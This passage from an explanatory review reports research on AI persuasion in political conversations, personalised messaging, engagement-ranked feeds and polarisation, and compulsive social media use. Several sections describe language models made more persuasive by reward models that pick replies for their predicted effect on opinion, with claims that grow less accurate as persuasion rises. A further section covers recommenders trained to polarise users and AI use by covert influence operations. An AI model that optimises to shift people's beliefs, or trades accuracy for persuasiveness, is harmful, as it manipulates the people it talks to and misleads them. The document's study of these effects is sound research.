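*Microtargeting* means choosing or writing a political message for an individual or a small group using data about them. The personality-matched adverts that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation cited drew 40 per cent more clicks. Few people click on any advert, so if the rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1.4 in 100, the advert has changed the behaviour of 4 people in 1,000. Getting someone to click is also different from persuading them to change their mind about a policy.

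Language models have made it easy to write a different message for every reader. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Matz and colleagues tested this in 2024 with adverts, political appeals and health messages matched to people's personality or political ideology. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence on tailoring as conflicting, with one study finding that messages matched to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones and another finding only small effects. The studies may disagree partly because they compared tailored messages with different alternatives. A matched message can be more persuasive than an average message without being more persuasive than the single message that works best overall.

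Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested personal data alongside other ways of making a model more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that was trying to move them towards a given position. The conversations averaged nine minutes and seven exchanges, though people could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee.

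The team tried three ways of using personal data. They gave the model the person's starting opinion and reasons for it, trained the model on conversations labelled with such information plus nine facts such as age, gender and party, or used the same information to choose between possible replies. They also trained models to be persuasive without personal data. They collected 56,283 further conversations and built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would move the person's opinion. At every turn of a conversation, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. OneRec similarly uses a reward model to pick the best of its generated videos.

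The table gives the effect of each change in percentage points, on top of whatever the model achieved without it.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Personal data, all three methods combined | +0.43 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | +2.29 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
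| Training on the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | +1.59 |

With the plain instruction, the models moved opinion by 8.34 points, so personal data increased the effect by about a twentieth. None of the three methods added as much as one point in any experiment. Choosing replies by their predicted effect increased the open models' persuasiveness much more. It raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a leading 2024 commercial model that did not use it. The gain was smaller for the commercial models, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because those models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

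This experiment does not rule out larger gains from richer data. The personalised model had one opinion, a short explanation and nine facts about each person, while a platform holds years of their behaviour. The model without personal data could still respond to what people said during the conversation, so the experiment measured the value of knowing something about them beforehand.

The persuasion seems to have come mostly from the amount of information. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. Several techniques that psychologists recommend, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. The changes that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A company or campaign that trained a model only to persuade would probably get more false claims too, whether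 or not it used personal data.

When the team contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift remained, so some influence on opinion can outlast a single conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports persistent effects, on moral judgements after 14 to 16 days. That study had 53 participants, mostly in their early twenties, of whom 47 returned, and the researchers designed it to detect only large effects.

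Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, who chose their own issues and prepared for them, by 8.3. The AI systems moved it by about 13. The debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, but the gain was not statistically significant.

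When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of a human writer, it lost its advantage and only matched the coached debaters. It normally sent 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The result supports the earlier finding that these systems persuade by supplying more information, and makes it less likely that they do so by finding each person's weak point. The AI's lead over human persuaders also held in nearly all of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined.

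In the final experiment, the AI systems affected behaviour as well as opinion: they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children. The researchers instructed the models on how to persuade but did not train them by RL on the people they talked to. Participants had also agreed to a paid conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. Most people give a political post in their feed less attention than that.

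### Deliberate misuse

Someone who wanted to change people's beliefs could use the same methods with a different reward. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* explored this in a simulated news service, training one recommender to polarise users politically and another to do the opposite. Like the user-tampering simulation, it used preset rules for how beliefs shift, so real readers might respond differently.

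Steering people with a recommender requires control of a platform, whereas persuading them in conversation requires only a language model. The small open model that reached 9 points could run on an ordinary laptop. Deceptive campaigns and scams have always needed people to write the messages, but a system that outperforms trained debaters, as in the 2026 experiments, removes that limit. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

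It is much less clear how often such systems would manipulate people rather than inform them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that earlier persuasion experiments did not record how often models used manipulative techniques, or whether those techniques changed people's minds. Most of those experiments also dealt with public policy and recruited people in Britain or the United States. None of the experiments described here found a platform deliberately using RL to shift its users' political views.

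### How much tailoring adds

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much people care about the choice and how soon afterwards it is measured. A 20-point bias between two meaningless squares is large, but it lasted only as long as a game that paid in cents. A shift of around 10 points on a political question matters more, though it was largest minutes after the conversation. In PEARL, the group that received RL-chosen messages walked about 4 per cent more than it otherwise would have, and this advantage shrank in the second month. No experiment here followed people for longer than six months.

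Tailoring political messages to the individual added little, and the same information-rich argument persuaded most people. Tailoring seems to matter more for health messages, at least for a few weeks, perhaps because people already accept that they should walk more and need the right prompt at the right moment. Even there, it helped only when the system learned from how people responded, not when it relied on a survey profile. Feeds learn from responses on a much larger scale, and a system that measures its own effect on people could become more persuasive without knowing much about any of them. This is consistent with the 2025 persuasion experiments, in which choosing replies for their measured effect increased the open models' persuasiveness more than personal data did.

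## Do engagement-ranked feeds change what people believe?

A political post in a feed may get only a few seconds of attention, far less than the conversations in the persuasion experiments got, but billions of people scroll through feeds for years. To find out whether this affects their beliefs, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users and then survey everyone in the study.

Most of these studies measure *affective polarisation*, which means hostility towards supporters of the opposing party, usually with a feeling thermometer on which people rate the other side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers often state effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 s.d. would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

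### What engagement ranking selects

A ranked feed can change beliefs only if it shows people something different from what they would otherwise have seen. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured that difference on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American participants, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed, then asked the participant about all the tweets in random order.

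The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 s.d. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 s.d. overall and 0.75 s.d. among political tweets. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 s.d.) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 s.d.).

Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They rated ranked tweets only slightly higher than chronological ones overall (0.06 s.d.), and rated ranked political tweets lower than chronological political tweets (0.18 s.d.). Yet Twitter's own live tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed.

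Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's 20 or so tweets by those answers, to see what a feed based on stated preferences would look like. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mostly because it removed tweets by the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, so the result might not hold for a platform that could search for civil posts from political opponents.

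The audit recorded what people saw at one point in time and how they felt straight after reading it, so it does not show whether those feelings lasted. It may also understate the effect of ranking on content. Some participants had presumably found accounts to follow through the ranked feed, so ranking had already shaped their chronological feeds too.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

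The largest experiments on lasting attitudes took place during the 2020 American election, when Meta worked with academics from several universities. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not block the findings. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, judged the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda".

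For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, people who kept the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The change therefore cut time on the platform by about a fifth. Some people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

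The chronological feed also changed what people saw on Facebook. Uncivil posts, about 3 per cent of the average feed, fell by 43 per cent. Political posts rose by 15 per cent, and posts from untrustworthy sources, initially 2.6 per cent of the feed, rose by 69 per cent. The chronological feed produced no significant change in affective polarisation, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in political knowledge.

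A second experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of Facebook users. It involved 23,000 users (Princeton University, 2023). Political news in their feeds fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31 per cent. Polarisation did not change significantly, but participants knew less about the news, since reshares include reliable reporting as well as rumour.

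The third tested the idea of the *echo chamber*, in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that half of what the median American user saw came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, and 15 per cent came from the other side. From 24 September to 23 December, they showed some of their 23,377 participants less content from like-minded sources. These sources fell to 36.2 per cent of views, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group, and were mostly replaced by sources without a clear leaning.

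Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effect on any of eight political outcomes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more. They also compared effects across subgroups, such as people with stronger views or less digital skill, and none of the 272 comparisons was significant. When treated participants did come across a like-minded post, they were more likely than the control group to respond to it.

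The researchers suggest several reasons why such a large change in the feed had so little effect. Political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed, and people also get information from television, friends and other websites. Opinions are also hard to shift in the middle of a bitter election. For ethical reasons, the team reduced exposure to like-minded sources instead of increasing it, and an increase might have had a larger effect on polarisation.

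### Meta's emergency changes

During the experiments, Meta altered the feed used for comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election. These were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud by making untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes in their paper.

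Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of all news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election, in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent protection against misinformation.

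A rough calculation suggests that Meta's changes do not account for the whole difference between the feeds. If the ranked feed's 2.6 per cent of untrustworthy content was 24 per cent below normal, the normal figure would be about 3.4 per cent, which is still lower than the chronological feed's figure of about 4.4 per cent. This correction is probably too large, because the experiment began almost six weeks before election day. But the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and election rumours may have been unusually common at the time, in which case Meta's changes reduced untrustworthy content by more than 24 per cent.

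The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, and only indirectly whether their attitudes changed. But it means the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked one, so it cannot show how people would have reacted to Facebook's everyday ranking. The comparison by Nyhan and colleagues is probably less affected, because both groups had ranked feeds.

Bagchi and colleagues also point out that academics register their plans before an experiment, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could therefore improve its feed until the study ended.

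### Turning X's ranking on and off

Almost everyone in the Facebook experiments had used a ranked feed for years, so the researchers could only test what happens when ranking stops. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both starting and stopping ranking on X, without the company's cooperation. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In the summer of 2023, the team paid 4,965 active American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed.

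Among those 1,206 people, turning on the ranked feed made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents.

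Turning the ranked feed off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation, which agrees with the Facebook results.

To look for an explanation, the team used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts under each setting for several hundred participants. The ranked feed had about 20 per cent more conservative posts than the chronological one and 3 per cent more liberal posts, but 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent fewer from political activists. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. They would still see those accounts' posts after returning to the chronological feed, which may be why turning the ranking off changes so little.

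This could also explain why experiments that replace a ranked feed find little effect, while a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether reduced their political polarisation. A similar experiment before the 2020 election reduced support for Trump, though not by enough to meet the study's threshold for significance. People lose the accounts they follow when they leave a platform, but not when only the order of their feed changes.

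However, this result may reflect who had chosen the chronological feed. These people were older, better educated and more interested in news, and choosing that feed took some effort. Gauthier and colleagues got the same result after adjusting for the differences they could measure, but they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still play a part.

It is also unclear why X's ranking favoured conservative posts. The ranked posts drew about five times as many likes as the chronological ones, so engagement alone may explain this. Elon Musk's preferences may have mattered too, though an earlier study found a similar lean on Twitter years before he bought the company.

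### Re-ranking hostile posts

Other researchers have left the platform's ranking in place and changed the position of particular posts. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under a different title), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted each user's X feed and re-ordered it within seconds. A language model checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

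The experiment took place in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and gave others extra hostile posts that agreed with their politics. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

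People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party at the end (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. In surveys inside the feed, people also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, and more when they saw extra ones, by 4 to 5 points out of 100. These effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey.

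The effects in the two groups were similar in size, although one group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw only 23 per cent more than its own. This fits the suggestion by Nyhan and colleagues that adding divisive material may have a larger effect than removing it. The support is weak because the confidence intervals are wide and the added posts all took the reader's own side.

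Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones, but political posts drew more than other posts. An engagement ranker could therefore increase hostility just by showing more political posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects would last. They held a competition for alternative ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they studied 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on desktop computers. A browser extension applied the methods to their feeds, except for a control group of 2,729 who kept their ordinary feeds. One method raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another did this and also lowered insults and outrage. A third replaced some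 political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. A fourth used posts that contradicted party stereotypes, and the last added news from 95 credible outlets.

Across all five methods, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 s.d. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap by 1.5 degrees. The biggest effects, a little over 0.04 s.d., came from adding news and from the method that also lowered insults and outrage.

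Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day and time on Facebook fell by 0.37, so a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing much use. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly in the groups that received added news or stereotype-breaking posts. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

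The overall effect on polarisation was only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Its size is still credible, because all five methods moved opinion in the same direction and a shift of 1 or 2 degrees matches earlier work. The extension did not affect phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same change across a whole platform might have a larger effect.

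### YouTube and the user's own choices

Concern about YouTube has centred on the *rabbit hole*, the idea that its recommendations lead people to ever more extreme videos. Viewing histories cannot show whether this happens, because they reflect both what YouTube offered and what the person wanted. Many researchers have therefore used bots, automated accounts that watch chosen videos and record what YouTube recommends next. Because the researchers control everything a bot watches, any change in the recommendations it receives must come from the system.

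Hosseinmardi and colleagues had each bot watch the videos that one real person had watched (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023). When bots with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier viewing. This suggests that people keep receiving extreme recommendations partly because they keep watching extreme videos.

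Audits disagree about the political direction of YouTube's recommendations. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* bases its conclusion on 360 bots with new accounts, divided into six groups from far left to far right. Another team asked real people to log in to their own accounts and click through more than 20 recommendations, and found that the recommendations leaned centre-right for everyone. The studies differed in the accounts they used, the videos they started from and how they judged a video's politics, any of which could change the result. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes a similar bot audit, which found a skew towards Republican videos. The researchers also modelled what the bots would have seen if recommendations had followed only likes, shares and similar measures, to check whether popularity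 could explain the skew.

Studies of people's browsing suggest that their own choices lead them to extreme YouTube channels, since many viewers arrive through links on other websites or because they already subscribe. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this does not rule out YouTube having first introduced them to those channels. The X experiment found that a ranked feed can introduce users to activist accounts.

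Experiments with bots can't show whether recommendations change opinions, so Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Some participants saw lists with two videos on each side of the issue, while others saw lists with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched.

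The slanted recommendation lists changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. In one of the three experiments, conservatives and some moderates became more conservative, by 0.03 and 0.05 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1, but most other effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The starting video had a clearer influence on moderates than the slant of the recommendations did.

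The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole effect directly by assigning people sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. It also produced no consistent evidence of polarisation. Liu and colleagues found that YouTube's real recommendations did not become more extreme from one video to the next, and that those following an extreme video were slightly more moderate.

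Sessions averaged 23 minutes, so these experiments cannot show what years of viewing do. They also cannot show what happens to a small number of susceptible people, and they don't test YouTube as it was before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm after criticism. *Consensus or conflict?*, a 2026 review of research on recommenders and polarisation, concludes that the evidence on filter bubbles is more consistent with narrower exposure than with complete isolation from other views.

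### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People and duration | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues | Three months, 2020 | Newest posts first | None detected |
| Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 people, three months, 2020 | A third fewer views of like-minded sources | None detected |
| X, Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 people, seven weeks, 2023 | Ranking turned on or off | On: 0.12 s.d. more conservative on policy and news. Off: none detected |
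| X, Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 people, one week, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, Stray and colleagues | 9,386 people, six months, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | Polarisation down by 0.027 s.d. |
| Imitation of YouTube, Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people, 23 minutes on average, 2021–24 | One-sided or increasingly extreme videos | Little or none |

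Studies of ranked feeds seem to conflict partly because they measure different outcomes. Ranking often changes the amount of some kinds of content people see by a third or more, but it has much smaller effects on what they think. So an audit that finds more anger in a ranked feed doesn't contradict an experiment that finds no change in its readers' politics.

The results on attitudes are also closer to each other than they look. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 s.d. or more, so their result is compatible with an effect of 0.027 s.d. The effect on X was close to 0.12 s.d., and it concerned views on current events, which probably shift more easily than feelings about a party. A shift of 0.027 s.d. would hardly be noticeable in one person, but a platform can apply the same change to all its users for years.

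Political posts made up about 7 per cent of the median Facebook user's feed, but about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X. Re-ordering an X feed therefore changes much more of what its user reads about politics.

Feeds keep changing, so a result from 2020 may not describe the same company's feed today. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examines Facebook's major ranking changes of 2016, 2018 and 2021. It finds a complex relationship between these changes and the share of political posts people saw, even for the 2021 change, which was meant to make political news less visible.

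Finally, experiments on individuals miss effects that spread through a whole network. People with a chronological feed still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked. Politicians, journalists and other users may also learn to write whatever the ranking rewards, which changes every feed, including those of the control group. For this reason, Stray and colleagues expect a less divisive ranking to have larger effects if a whole platform adopts it. By the same reasoning, the experiments may understate the harm done by engagement ranking.

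### Isolating reinforcement learning

These experiments cannot show whether RL makes a difference, because they compare whole feeds. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes the choice of accounts, the amount of news and the order of posts at once, whether or not the company trained the ranking with RL. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes, which doesn't require RL. YouTube has used RL to nominate some of its videos, but studies using bots record only the final list, not which part of the system chose each video. So neither the hostile tweets on Twitter nor the lack of an effect on Facebook is evidence about whether RL is safe.

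A test of RL would have to keep everything else the same. A platform could randomly assign users to two versions of its feed with the same network design, supply of posts and reward. One version would optimise only immediate rewards, while the other would count rewards over several weeks. Google's SlateQ test on YouTube's homepage came close to this design, but it measured only engagement. Each version should also learn only from its own users, since mixed data would hide how people respond to a policy over time. Engineers would have to avoid retuning either version during the test, or record every change and apply it to both.

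The test should last at least six months, because users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. It should include new users, because the X experiment suggests that first exposure matters most and that its effects persist. Before, during and after the test, researchers would survey participants' political views and their feelings about the other party. They would also ask everyone to choose from the same fixed set of posts or videos, away from the feed. If the two groups began choosing differently, their tastes would have diverged, and the difference could not be due only to what the feed was offering at the time.

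Researchers could track engagement over time to see whether the RL version was giving up early reward for later gain, as the simulated recommender did when it showed users articles from the other side. If so, the RL group would engage less than the myopic group at first and more later. The same pattern could appear if the system was trying unfamiliar posts to learn what people like, so the researchers would need the fixed set of choices to tell the two apart. At the end, they could give both groups the same feed for a few months to see whether any differences faded.

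To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.027 s.d. that Stray and colleagues found, such a test would need about 21,500 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier answers. The difference between two ranked feeds could easily be half as large, and detecting it would take about 86,000 people in each group. Platforms run live tests on far more people than that, but persuading so many to answer surveys for months would be expensive, and only the platform could supply the two versions of the feed.

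Researchers would also have to decide in advance when to stop, since they would be deliberately running a system that might change people for the worse. The 2020 Facebook project had a stopping rule modelled on those in clinical trials. The team would have ended the intervention before the election if measures of participants' welfare had changed much more than expected.

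## Do engagement-ranked feeds cause compulsive use or harm well-being?

Twitter's live tests showed that people spend more time with a ranked feed, but the audit of 806 Americans found that participants liked the political tweets in it less than those in a chronological feed. A platform that looks only at behaviour would count the ranked feed as a success. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest emptied it. The guest may love crisps or may wish someone would take the bowl away. The host would not have this doubt about a bowl of salad.

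### Why a longer session can be a worse one

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. *System 2* thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants.

Suppose Ruth opens her video app. Each video that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W if she spent it on something else. After each video, system 2 wants another with probability q. With probability p, the video appeals to system 1, and Ruth automatically watches the next one even if system 2 has had enough. Once system 2 has had enough, she leaves after the first video that doesn't appeal to system 1.

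On average, a session then contains 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants and p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. Her net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9. Ruth wants ten videos, which together leave her 5 better off. If p is 0.5, she also watches one video she doesn't want, so the session lasts 11 videos and her benefit is 4. If the platform finds more gripping videos and p rises to 0.8, the session grows to 14 videos and her benefit falls to 1. If the platform instead kept p at 0.5 and found videos of which she wanted 13, the session would also last 14 videos, but her benefit would rise to 5.5.

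Ruth's benefit turns negative once p exceeds about 0.83. System 2 decides whether to open the app, so at that point she stops using it. The platform would have seen her sessions grow steadily longer until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as a reason why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

The platform in this model aims only to make people happy. It fails because it assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want, and a company that earns money from viewing has less reason to notice this mistake. The model gives some support to rewarding an algorithm for return visits, as Kuaishou's RLUR does, because system 2 decides whether Ruth comes back, while system 1 prolongs her sessions. This reasoning holds only if she opens the app deliberately.

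### Can users retrain the feed?

Ruth might try to teach the app what she wants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how patient she would have to be. In this version, system 2 decides whether to start a video and system 1 decides how long to watch it. Everyone watches tempting videos for longer, but Ruth gets more out of another kind, such as documentaries, while other users prefer the tempting ones. The algorithm maximises watch time and infers from each user's choices which type they are.

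To get documentaries, Ruth has to skip a tempting video that she would have enjoyed a little. She loses its value, r(a), and in return the app shows her documentaries, worth r(b) each, from then on. If γ is the discount factor she applies to her own future, skipping pays only when

1/(1 − γ) > r(b)/(r(b) − r(a))

The left side is roughly how many videos ahead she considers. If a documentary is worth 10 to her and a tempting video 8, she has to look at least 5 videos ahead to skip the tempting one. If the tempting video is worth 9.5, she has to look 20 ahead. A less patient user watches the tempting videos and keeps getting them.

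A button that signals disinterest lowers the requirement, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If tempting videos hold Ruth twice as long as documentaries and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1, the requirement falls from 5 videos to 3.5. The algorithm still optimises only for watch time, but it learns sooner what sort of user she is.

These thresholds apply when most other users prefer the tempting videos. If enough people share Ruth's tastes, she doesn't need to be especially patient. In that case, she can also steer an algorithm with fewer skips if it plans further ahead, because it gives more weight to the viewing it would lose if she kept skipping. Shirali assumes that users know what each video is worth to them and that the algorithm is given their strategies, which makes steering look easier than it is in practice.

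### How much use is against people's own wishes?

Economists call a product addictive if using it now makes people use it more later (*habit formation*) and people use it more than they had planned (*self-control problems*). DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, does not recognise social media addiction, but researchers can still measure both components.

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital addiction* (2026). Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their usual use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was using the apps 12 minutes a day less than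 the control group.

To measure self-control, the team gave randomly chosen participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on each app. Limits took effect the next day, and the tool blocked the app once the time was up. Of those offered the tool, 89 per cent used it, and app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks, which suggests that some had trouble limiting their use on their own.

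The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimated effect was less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The 31 per cent covers everything that makes these apps hard to stop using, including messages from friends, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook adverts, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own goals, which probably made the limits more effective. On the other hand, the share rises when the researchers reweight their sample to resemble the American population, and they ran the experiment before short videos spread across platforms.

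People can overuse something and still value it. The team estimates that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of the value Americans get from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

*Digital Addiction* (2022), the same team's first paper on the experiment, reported that people pay little attention to habit formation and are partly unaware of their self-control problems. In Kleinberg's model, by contrast, system 2 predicts its own lapses correctly. Real users may therefore keep opening an app well after Ruth deletes it in the model. Over 70 per cent of the participants often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which looks like a habit rather than a fresh decision each morning.

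Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, looked for similar patterns in viewing logs from 10,000 volunteers on one short-video app and 1,411 users of Kuaishou. For each video they added the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video that the person watched, and treated the total as the person's enjoyment. They then fitted the equation

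enjoyment = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is based on the time spent on the current video and T on the viewing that came before it in the session. A positive w means that earlier viewing makes the current video more engaging, and the team calls this addiction. It was positive in both datasets. By their measure, the build-up lasted 6.7 minutes among the volunteers and 4.9 minutes on Kuaishou before people began to tire. Data from an online shop showed almost no build-up.

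This measures momentum within a session. Someone absorbed in a good series would also produce a positive w, and nobody asked the users whether they had wanted to stop. The enjoyment score also includes the share of the video watched, which by definition rises with viewing time. Xu and colleagues conclude that younger people are more prone to addiction, but the gap is small. Of the users with a positive w, 35.9 per cent were aged 18 to 35, 34.1 per cent were 36 to 55, and 30 per cent were older. These shares also depend on how many people of each age were in the data.

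The team then trained a language model to imitate these users and used it to test feeds with more categories of video. In the simulation, the build-up shortened from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3. If real people behave like the simulated ones, more varied feeds might make it easier to stop. Xu and colleagues also point out that a company could use the same simulator to schedule videos for adults so that they keep coming back without burning out.

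### What happens to people's mood when they stop?

The largest experiment on this question was part of the research project that Meta and outside academics ran around the 2020 American election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups would leave and differ mainly in how long they were away.

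Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. The index improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. It improved by 0.041 among those who left Instagram, but that effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, the average effect in a review of psychological treatments was 0.27.

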